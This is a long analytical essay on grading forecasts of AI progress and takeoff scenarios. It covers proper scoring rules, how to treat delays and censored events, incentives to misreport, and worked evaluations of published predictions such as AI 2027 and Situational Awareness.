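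The schedule is in a similar position. The speed-up from AI has arrived on time or early, while most other measures have been running at about three-quarters of the story's pace. The superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027. The only clear failure is the group's own August forecast, which was too slow. A grader has to score that forecast separately from the 2025 story, even though the error was in the story's direction. The story did well on this measure, while the later model, built to improve on its predecessor, did badly.

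Even people who take the evidence very seriously disagree about the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

Better evidence could come fairly soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. With both kinds of data over time, a grader could see whether progress stays fast when R&D compute grows slowly.

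Comparing labour uplift with the speed of progress would be even more useful. Cotra argues that uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old rate. If uplift went from 10 to 20 over the next year and progress stayed at twice the old rate, AI would be doing a great deal of research, but diminishing returns would be offsetting the extra uplift. If progress rose to three or four times the old rate with no extra computing power, the loop would be working as AI 2027 describes. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop doesn't accelerate, so a single rise to three times the old rate would not be enough to show that it does.

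### When a delay counts as refutation

If the AI researcher hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, some people will say that it's still coming. When Tetlock interviewed experts whose predictions had failed, they often told him that they had been early rather than wrong, a defence he called "off on timing" in *Expert Political Judgment*. People whose forecasts had failed relied on this and similar defences much more than those whose forecasts had come true.

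The defence is sometimes correct. AI company leaders, for example, were mostly right about what was coming, though by Todd's estimate it took up to a year longer than they expected. The trouble is that the defence has no expiry date. A writer can supply one with a rule like this, published with the scenario:

1. The clock for each link starts when its condition is met, not on a calendar date.
2. The writer states how long the effect may take under the scenario's mechanism, as a probability for each length of time, and does the same for the strongest rival.
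3. The mechanism has failed at that link once the chance it gave to so long a wait is less than a tenth of the chance the rival gave.
4. The condition has a final date of its own, after which the links leading up to it have failed.
5. Any later version is a new forecast and can't rescue the old one.

One example is the claim that algorithmic progress at a company will triple after it gets a superhuman coder. Suppose the chance that the tripling hasn't happened yet halves every six months if the loop is the mechanism, but the tripling has only a 5% chance of happening each year if compute growth is.

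| Months without a tripling | Chance under the loop | Chance under compute growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 97% | 0.513 |
| 12 | 25% | 95% | 0.263 |
| 18 | 12.5% | 93% | 0.135 |
| 21 | 9% | 91% | 0.097 |

The link fails 21 months after the coder arrives. If the coder arrives in March 2027, the deadline is December 2028, and if it arrives in 2032, the writer still gets 21 months. The threshold of a tenth is a convention. It lowers someone who started at even odds to about 9%, but someone who was 90% sure of the loop would still be at 47%. That person could reasonably ask for a stricter threshold, as long as they did so beforehand.

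A writer could keep the claim safe for a decade or more by setting the median wait at five years, but a quick tripling would then provide little support for it. The probability of a tripling within six months is 2.5% under compute growth, 50% under the original claim, and about 7% under the five-year version. A tripling that early would therefore favour the original claim over compute growth by about 20 to 1, and the five-year version by less than 3 to 1.

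The final date in the fourth part of the rule affects forecasters differently. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ended in April 2030, so he gave a 10% chance to a longer wait. If April 2030 passes without an automated coder or a deliberate slowdown, his account will reach the threshold against a rival who was certain that no automated coder would arrive by then. Lifland's interval ended in October 2070. His start date can't fail in the same way for more than forty years, so graders who want to test his view of the mechanism sooner must rely on what he expects to happen once the coder exists.

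## Choosing scoring rules that reward honest reports

To decide whether a delay refutes a mechanism, the grader compares probabilities that the writer published beforehand. The writer can therefore publish numbers they don't believe, such as probabilities that imply a very long wait, to make a refutation unlikely. Whether this helps them depends on how the grader turns probabilities into a score.

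### What makes a rule proper

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why strictness is necessary, using a rule that pays every expert $5 whatever happens. This rule is proper because experts gain nothing by lying, but it gives them no reason to be accurate.

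The two best-known strictly proper rules are the *Brier score* and the *log score*. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and nearer to zero is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy first stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

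The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If a writer believes that an event has probability q and reports p, their expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only if p equals q. For example, a writer who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.33 if they report 90%.

The proof for the log score works for any number of outcomes. Suppose the writer believes the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and reports p₁, p₂ and so on. The expected score of that report, minus the expected score of an honest one, is:

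Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 0

The inequality holds because ln x is never more than x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Any dishonest report therefore has a lower expected score.

Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. The *linear score*, for example, is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A writer who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.52 from reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 from reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) rejects the linear score for this reason.

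### Separating the mechanism from the date

The log score is especially useful for takeoff scenarios because it splits into parts. Let M be the claim that the scenario's mechanism operates and produces the predicted outcome, and T the period in which the outcome arrives. Since the probability of both is P(M) × P(T given M), and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln P(M and T) = ln P(M) + ln P(T given M)

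A grader can report the two terms separately, and they still add up to the log score of the whole forecast. In this invented example, two writers make forecasts about the same mechanism.

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of M | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| If M, outcome in 2027 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| If M, outcome in 2028 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| If M, outcome later | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Their scores depend on what happens:

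| What happens | A: mechanism | A: date | A: total | B: mechanism | B: date | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, in 2027 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.91 |
| M, in 2028 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −1.71 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −3.22 |
| M, later | −0.51 | −1.61 | −2.12 | −1.61 | −0.36 | −1.97 |
| M fails | −0.92 | – | −0.92 | −0.22 | – | −0.22 |

If M operates but the outcome comes after 2028, B has the better total score, although A thought the mechanism three times as likely. This is because A scored 1.10 better on the mechanism but 1.25 worse on the date. Readers should prefer A for its account of the causes and B for its dates.

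If M fails, neither writer gets a score for the date. The grader should leave that cell blank rather than enter a zero, because zero is the best possible log score. Averaging in zeros would give a perfect date score to a writer whose mechanisms all failed.

The same row applies when a writer gets the date right but the mechanism wrong. If extra computing power, rather than M, produces the outcome in 2027, A gets −0.92 and no credit for having put 50% on that year. If the writers also want a score for dates under other mechanisms, they can publish those probabilities too, and the grader adds ln P(T given not M).

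The total is proper because the four rows are the only possible outcomes, so the proof for the log score applies to them. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show more generally that if a grader scores each part of a forecast with a proper rule, including the conditional parts, the sum is also proper. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) uses this to score linked quantities one at a time.

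The parts don't need equal weights either, because a weighted sum of proper scores is proper, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* explains. But changing the weights can change who wins. If the mechanism counts double, A beats B in the third row by −2.63 to −3.58. The grader therefore has to set the weights before anyone knows the outcome.

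The choice of rule matters as much. When there are several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for all of them. In the third row, A wins on the Brier score, with a penalty of 1.06 against B's 1.38, but B wins on the log score. The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, which was 14% for B and 12% for A. The Brier score also heavily penalises B for putting 80% on a single wrong outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Honest reporting is the best strategy under each rule, so a writer has no reason to mind which one the grader picks, as long as the grader picks it in advance.

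### Giving credit for a near miss

Suppose a superhuman coder arrives in 2029. One writer had put 10% on 2029 and 90% on 2028, and another had put 10% on 2029 and 90% on 2035. Both get a log score of −2.30, although the first mostly expected the coder one year too early and the second six years too late.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, takes that distance into account:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

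F(t) is the writer's probability that the event happens by time t. H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?", added up over time. It is proper for the same reason as the Brier score, and lower scores are better.

With yearly forecasts, the grader squares the gap between F and H at the end of each year and adds up the squares. The writer who favoured 2028 has a gap of 0.9 at the end of that year and none afterwards, so their CRPS is 0.81 years. The writer who favoured 2035 has a gap of 0.9 at the end of every year from 2029 to 2034, so their CRPS is 4.86 years. For a writer who names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years they missed by.

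*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. For example, a writer might give a 45% chance that current methods produce a takeoff in 2027, a 45% chance that takeoff has to wait for new methods until 2037, and a 10% chance of something in between in 2032. Their CRPS, where lower is better, is 2.53 years if the takeoff comes in 2027 but 2.03 if it comes in 2032. The log score, where higher is better, puts the two outcomes in the right order, with −0.80 for 2027 and −2.30 for 2032.

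Forecasts of takeoff dates may often have two peaks like this, so the log score is the safer main rule. Reporting the CRPS beside it shows how far a forecast missed. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* also recommends always including the log score.

Both rules need some preparation. The CRPS can become infinite if a writer gives any probability to "never". If that probability is 20%, the penalty grows by 0.04 for every year after the event, without end, so the grader has to stop counting at a fixed date. For the log score, the grader should ask for probabilities over fixed periods, such as quarters, rather than a smooth curve. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the log score encouraged entrants to put artificial spikes on the exact values the data could take. A scenario writer could likewise put spikes on the first day of each month if the grader dates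 events only to the month.

### When a forecast affects its own condition

A grader can score a conditional claim only if its condition occurs, and ignore it otherwise. This is still proper if the writer can't influence the condition. Suppose that the condition has probability a, and that the writer believes the effect would then follow with probability q but reports p. The expected Brier penalty is:

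a × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

An honest report still has the lowest expected penalty, because *a*, the probability that the condition occurs, doesn't depend on the report. But when *a* is small, a dishonest report raises the expected penalty only slightly. Reporting 90% instead of an honest 50% adds 0.16 if the condition is certain to occur, and 0.0016 if it has a 1% chance.

The argument fails if the forecast affects whether the condition occurs. This problem is well known from *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the forecasts for the other options become void.

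In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If they report their true view of solar but claim that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the lie about wind doesn't reduce their earnings because nobody will ever check it.

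A forecaster working alone has a similar temptation, because some futures are easier to predict than others. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a choice between two actions that succeed with probabilities of 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster steers the decision maker to the better action and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who correctly gives the worse action a 25% chance but claims that the better one has only a 20% chance steers the decision maker to the worse action and expects a penalty of 0.19. The false forecast can't be checked, because the better action is never taken.

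The equivalent for AI would be a writer who advises a government on a treaty. Suppose they think a superhuman AI researcher has a 5% chance of existing by 2028 with the treaty and a 50% chance without it. Their expected Brier penalty is about 0.05 if the government signs and 0.25 if it doesn't, so they expect a better score with the treaty whether or not it is a good idea. They can make the government more likely to sign by exaggerating their forecast for a world without the treaty, which won't be scored if the government signs.

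Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this in general. One known solution is for the decision maker to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues show that every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the grader then divides each score by that chance to correct for how rarely the option comes up. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the chances as long as they trust that none is zero. But a government is unlikely to decide by lottery whether to allow superintelligence. Boeken and colleagues also suggest correcting the score for how predictable each future was, but their estimate for yes-or-no outcomes needs at least two observations of every condition that occurs, and takeoff will happen only once.

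The danger depends on the condition. A scenario writer can do little to bring about a superhuman coder, so scoring forecasts of what would follow from one is fairly safe. If the condition is a policy, and officials read the forecast before they decide, a good score is weaker evidence of honesty.

Conditional forecasts are still useful in such cases, because an unconditional forecast may have no correct value. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many. But it is correct to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

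Voiding a claim also changes which question the writer has a reason to answer. Imagine 100 futures, of which 50 are heading for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Governments see it coming and stop it in 25 of those 50, and don't intervene in any of the other 75 futures. Without any intervention, the chance of an AI researcher would be 50%. But if the grader voids the claim whenever governments intervene, 75 futures remain and 25 of them contain an AI researcher, so the best report is 33%. Checking the AI Futures Project's "technically feasible" forecasts only in worlds without a slowdown would likewise give the forecasters a reason to report a lower number than the one they announced.

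### Events that have not happened yet

In December 2026, every forecast of superintelligence is *censored*, meaning that the event hasn't happened by the scoring date, c. The grader can still score the forecast as ln S(c), where S(c) is the *survival probability*, the probability the writer gave to the event not happening by c. If the event has happened, the grader uses the ordinary log score for the period in which it did.

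Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this combination is proper if the reason for censoring is unrelated to the date of the event. That assumption fails if governments adopt a slowdown because a takeoff looks close, for the same reason that the void claim produced 33%. If the grader fixes one scoring date in advance, the earlier proof is enough, because "not yet" is one more outcome.

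Suppose no automated coder exists at the end of April 2030 and nobody has slowed AI down. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a wait that long about a 10% chance, so his score would be about −2.3. Halstead gave it slightly less than 40% and would get about −0.9, and Lifland gave it slightly less than 50% and would get about −0.7. Two forecasters who agree about the years up to 2030 would get the same score, however much they disagree about later years.

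Censoring also prevents the grader from separating mechanism and date. Suppose nothing has happened by the end of 2028, and nobody knows whether M has failed or is only late. Writer A gave a probability of 0.52 to nothing happening by then, made up of 0.40 for failure and 0.12 for a later arrival. Writer B gave it 0.94. Their interim scores are −0.65 and −0.06. If M then produces the outcome in 2031, A gets another −1.47 and B another −1.90, for the totals in the table of −2.12 and −1.97. Interim scoring therefore doesn't distort the final result, but B's large lead at the end of 2028 comes mostly from having expected M to fail, when M was only late.

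Medical researchers have long scored predictions about patients who are still alive when a study ends, and several of their usual measures are improper. *Concordance* measures only whether a model puts events in the right order. Rindt and colleagues built a false forecast that scored 0.749 on concordance, while the true probabilities scored 0.541. On the log score, the false forecast did far worse, scoring −11.03 against −1.38 for the true probabilities.

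A version of the CRPS for censored data, the *survival-CRPS*, rewards a forecaster for claiming that the event is certain by the scoring date. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff a 40% chance of coming at the end of 2028 and a 60% chance of coming at the end of 2040, and the grader scores the forecast at the end of 2030. If the takeoff comes in 2028, the rule counts the squared gap between forecast and outcome for all 12 years up to 2040. If it hasn't come by the end of 2030, the rule counts nothing after that date, so probability placed after 2030 can only worsen the score. The honest forecast has an expected score of 1.92 years, and moving the 60% to the last day of 2030 improves it to 0.48 (lower is better). A grader can remove this incentive by stopping the count at the end of 2030 in every case, which gives both forecasts an expected score of 0.48.

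The Brier score has a survival version too, which gives extra weight to some cases to make up for the censored ones. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues found in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) that it favours forecasts that are too early when some people never experience the event during the study. They warn that the log version can also become improper under those conditions, although it behaved well in their simulations. A grader with a single event and a fixed scoring date doesn't need the weights and can use the ordinary Brier score to grade forecasts of whether the event will have happened by then.

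### What popular schemes reward

Most gradings of AI scenarios don't use probabilities. They sort predictions into hits, partial hits and misses, and report the share of each. This rewards writers for predicting only what they are nearly sure of. Partial credit makes the problem worse by rewarding vagueness. If a hit earns one point and a partial hit earns half a point, a claim vague enough to always be partly true earns 0.5, while a precise claim with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 on average.

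Attaching a probability to each claim helps only if the grader uses it. Some graders count a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, so a writer who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

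Schemes that score a single date differ in which date they reward. Those dates can be far apart, as they are for the invented forecast near the beginning, in which the years from 2026 to 2030 had probabilities of 8%, 20%, 17%, 12% and 9%.

| What earns credit | Best date to report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the exact year | The most likely year | 2027 |
| Landing within a year either way | The middle of the likeliest three-year window | 2028 |
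| A small error in years | The median | 2029 |
| A small squared error | The mean | About 2030 at the earliest |

Someone with these beliefs could publish any of the four dates, depending on how they expected the grader to score it. If the grader doesn't announce a scoring rule, readers can't tell whether two writers with different dates hold different beliefs.

Giving credit for landing within a year of the right date encourages uncertain writers to hide their uncertainty. Suppose writers can spread probability over many years, and their score is the total probability they put within a year of the correct one. The honest forecast in the example scores at most about 0.35 on average, while putting 100% on 2028 scores 0.49. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a rule of this kind for weather forecasts and find it improper. A grader can still use a window to match late events with predictions, but the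 window shouldn't determine the writer's score.

Scoring only the most likely path can mean scoring one that starts with the less likely first step. Suppose a writer gives a 60% chance to an early superhuman coder and 40% to a late one. After an early coder, the takeoff could be fast (35%), medium (35%) or slow (30%). After a late one, it has a 90% chance of being slow. The most likely path is then a late coder followed by a slow takeoff, at 36%, while no path with an early coder exceeds 21%.

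| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Early coder, fast takeoff | 21% |
| Early coder, medium takeoff | 21% |
| Early coder, slow takeoff | 18% |
| Late coder, slow takeoff | 36% |
| Late coder, faster takeoff | 4% |

The single most likely path starts with a late coder, even though the writer thinks the coder is more likely to arrive early. If the score depends only on the path, the writer should tell the story with the late coder, which will mislead readers about when the writer expects the coder to arrive. A scenario can avoid this by publishing separate probabilities for the main events alongside its story.

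Rescaling a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally happens with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a baseline by the largest improvement possible. Subtracting only the baseline's score keeps the rule proper, because the writer's report doesn't affect that score.

### How much a surprise should cost

The log score and the Brier score differ most when something happens that a forecaster considered nearly impossible.

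| Probability given to what happened | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.81 |
| 4% | −3.22 | 0.92 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0% | −∞ | 1 |

Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% for an event that then happens worsens the log score by 2.30, but the Brier score by only 0.018. This is a good reason to use the log score for takeoff forecasts, because a government may prepare for a 1% risk of losing control of AI and ignore a 0.1% risk. The AI Futures Project's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied. If that speed-up is counted as having happened, the forecast's log score is below −3.22, which is worse than the total of −2.77 for forecasting four coin flips at 50% each.

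The case against the log score is that a single event can outweigh a long record. The penalty for giving 0.1% to something that happens is about the same as the total penalty for giving 50% to the outcome of each of ten coin flips. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the log score's penalties as harsh regardless of how close the rest of the forecast was, and Chen and colleagues exclude it from their analysis because it can be infinite. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

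Grading mistakes are another problem for claims about mechanisms, because grading them usually requires someone's judgment. A proper scoring rule gives writers a reason to forecast the judge's ruling rather than the event itself. If a writer thinks a proposed mechanism has a 0.1% chance of being true, but that the judge would wrongly confirm a false mechanism 1% of the time, the best report is about 1.1%. Reporting 0.1% instead would barely affect the writer's Brier score, but under the log score, one wrong ruling could ruin their record.

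A sensible compromise is to use the log score but treat every yes-or-no probability below 0.1% as 0.1% and every one above 99.9% as 99.9%. The rule is still proper, because writers with more extreme beliefs lose nothing by reporting them. Reports of 0.01% and 0.1% get the same score, but a handful of takeoff predictions is too few to check the difference between them.

### Motives outside the score

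All the proofs assume that forecasters care only about their expected score. Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, studied experts who also care about the decision their forecast will influence, and found that they usually have an incentive to misreport. He proposed compensating them to cancel out that interest, but to set the amount, the grader has to know how much the decision is worth to them. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and many AI company employees own shares that could lose value in one. Neither group is likely to change its forecasts to gain a few points, but both have interests besides accuracy.

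Attention is a more common motive. Suppose a writer thinks a takeoff in 2027 has a 20% chance. Reporting 50% lowers their expected log score by only 0.19, and nobody will calculate the score until the year is over. The dramatic forecast attracts readers immediately. A grader can discourage exaggeration by publishing scores often and keeping old forecasts easy to find, but can't make readers care about either.

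A proper scoring rule can fail in a contest even when forecasters care only about winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that rewarding only the top ranks encourages forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. It quotes a competitor who modelled each game's likely result, then the forecasts his rivals would probably submit, and then chose his own entry to beat them. Studying rivals also takes time away from improving the forecast.

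Rewarding only the best score encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs, especially when they are scored on a single event. If a takeoff happens by 2030, whoever gave it the highest probability scores best, and if it doesn't, whoever gave it the lowest does. Someone who believes the probability is 30% can't win by reporting that figure if rivals' forecasts range from 10% to 60%. By their own estimate, they would have a 30% chance of winning if they reported 61% and a 70% chance if they reported 9%. An honest forecaster has a better chance when there are many independent questions, but predictions about a single takeoff tend to succeed or fail together.

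Organisers can remove this incentive by awarding the prize by lottery, where each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to how much their Brier score improves on their rivals' average. Public reputation has no organiser who could do this, so after a takeoff in 2027, journalists would look for the people who had been certain of it and give much less attention to someone who had said 40% with good reasons.

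## Running the evaluation: baselines, graders and small samples

A fair record of a scenario needs an evaluator who checks all of its claims, because the public may remember only the people who sounded most certain. The evaluator must decide which sentences count as claims, what counts as half right and whom to compare the writer with. These choices can easily change the verdict, so the evaluator should make them before looking at what happened.

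### The order of work

1. Save a dated copy of the scenario, including its appendices and models.
2. List the claims, with the date on which each is due. Leave out any that were already true on the day of publication, and mark the rest as claims about mechanism, schedule or both.
3. Give each claim a baseline, such as the probability that a simple rule or an informed outsider would have given it at the time.
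4. Group the claims that share a cause, set the weights, and decide how to treat partial successes.
5. Ask at least two people who didn't write the scenario to grade the claims separately, and publish how often they agreed.
6. Report the mechanism and the schedule separately, along with the number of claims that aren't due yet.
7. Repeat the grading on dates fixed in advance, and keep the earlier grades visible.

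An evaluator who comes to a scenario late already knows many of the outcomes. One remedy is to set rules only for claims that are still undecided. Another is to ask someone who hasn't followed the subject to list the claims from the text alone.

The rate at which graders agree means little if nearly every claim gets the same verdict. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

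Suppose two graders each mark 80% of the claims as correct. Even if they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Three evaluations of one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. At least three people have graded it. An audit published in June 2025 compared the essay's growth rates with public data, *How did Leo do* (Harris, March 2026) covered the whole essay, and a scorecard published in June 2026 covered eight headline predictions.

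| | Audit, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Scorecard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Growth in computing power, algorithms and spending | The whole essay | Eight headline predictions |
| Who did the analysis | The author | Claude, with criticism from Gemini | The author, with much help from Claude |
| Worst result | Revenue | Revenue | Open-source models |

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Harris called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because the best figure in March was $60 billion, but the prediction wasn't due yet. Aschenbrenner's essay has revenue doubling about every six months, so a rate of $100 billion at the end of June implies about $67 billion in mid-March (100 ÷ 2^(3.5/6)). By that measure, revenue was about a month behind. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected that an error of less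 than a factor of two wasn't so bad.

But the $60 billion was a generous count. OpenAI alone had about $25 billion that spring, which would put revenue more than eight months behind. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The prediction was nearly right if it meant the leading companies combined, but wrong if it meant a single company. An evaluator has to decide from the text which was meant, before knowing which reading helps the writer.

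The choice of unit can matter just as much. Aschenbrenner's trend implied that by June 2025 the largest training cluster would have about 300,000 top chips and draw 0.3 gigawatts. The largest cluster any company had disclosed had around 100,000 chips and drew about 0.15 gigawatts, a third of the projected chips but half the projected power. The audit's author judged the chip count to be about half an order of magnitude behind schedule but accepted the power draw as within the essay's margin of error.

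Other parts of the audit were very unlikely to contradict the essay. Aschenbrenner expected algorithms to become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, and the auditor found the evidence consistent with anything from 1.6 to 6.3 times. Compounded over four years, that range gives a total gain of between 6 and 1,600 times.

The scorecard's author chose a different prediction as the worst, namely that open-source models would fade as companies guarded their methods. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. One reader replied that this was still too far behind to count as a clear miss. The author conceded that whether open models had faded and whether secrecy gave a lasting lead were separate questions, and that the second was less settled. In a comment on Harris's evaluation, the author also wondered whether the verdict should be "right mechanism, wrong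 conclusion", because Chinese companies may have caught up partly by training on the outputs of American models. Recording that verdict requires scoring the mechanism and the conclusion separately.

The scorecard states in advance what would change each verdict, a practice more evaluators should copy. For example, the open-source prediction becomes undecided again if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

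The three evaluations are not fully independent. The scorecard cites the audit for its verdict that effective compute is on track, and the audit's data were a year old by then. The scorecard's author had also read Harris's evaluation, and both evaluations relied on Claude, so if Claude misread a passage of the essay, both could easily contain the same mistake. None of the three yet provides much evidence about the essay's main claim. The scorecard lists three predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided, including those about AGI and superintelligence.

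### What the percentages leave out

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its authors grade in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit earns half a point.

The difference was much larger for the 2025 predictions. Two of the ten were hits and five were partial hits, which gives a score of 20% if partial hits count as zero and 45% if they count as half. Only 8 of the 59 earlier predictions were partial hits. The new predictions may have contained more conditions, or the graders may have become more lenient. Leniency is hard to rule out because the writers grade their own predictions. They reduce the problem by publishing a reason for every verdict and never editing the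 original wording, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

A year's results are also a very small sample. Full hits fell from five out of ten for the 2024 predictions to two out of ten for 2025. Randomly assigning those seven hits among the 20 predictions would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time. Even the full record of 33 out of 69 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, assuming the predictions are independent.

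According to the State of AI Report, its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. An evaluator can score the timing as a miss and record separately that the event came later. The evaluator should recheck every old claim after the same number of years, because looking only for late successes would make any writer seem merely early.

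In *AI 2027 Tracker*, 51% of the 53 predictions are at least on track, or 87% if undecided predictions are excluded, but only 26% of all 53 are confirmed. One person approves every change of status, using evidence that AI agents collect each week. The author also calibrates the statuses partly against the AI Futures Project's grading, so the tracker's broad agreement with that grading is only weak evidence that the grading is right.

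Early gradings tend to be favorable because the first predictions are the easiest. Predictions due within a few months mostly test whether the writer understood the present. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Since the scenario starts in April, this implies about 0.83 times the predicted pace (five months' progress in six). Using data up to the end of the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated about 0.65.

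### Skill against a baseline

A tally of hits doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Predicting that the sun will rise gives a perfect record, and predicting ten specific company takeovers and getting three right might be remarkable. *Skill* measures the improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

As with the climate projections, a skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. Skill scores are generally improper, so they are better for describing a finished record than for deciding who wins a prize.

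The table below uses data from AI Digest's 2025 survey, which Epoch AI helped analyse. The survey's 421 participants forecast how AI would develop during the year. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The skill column uses the simplest baseline, which assumes no change. Where OpenAI's o3 model had raised a score during the survey, the table starts from the higher score.

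| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
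| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

The forecasters clearly beat "no change" on six of the seven questions. On the other, they expected far more public concern than there was, and their error was so large relative to the small actual change that the average skill across all seven is about −0.1, while the median is 0.57. An evaluator should show the individual results, because either summary alone would mislead.

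The starting figure for revenue was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate. If all participants did this, the old figure explains about half of the error on a log scale, and underestimated growth explains the other half.

A forecast of no change is easy to beat for AI, where nearly everyone expects progress, so the fair comparison is usually with a continued trend. For rare events, though, predicting no change can be surprisingly accurate. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* scores predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly declare nuclear weapons, and predictions made in 1997 about which borders would change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for only five of the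 42 nuclear questions, so always answering no would have been right 88% of the time.

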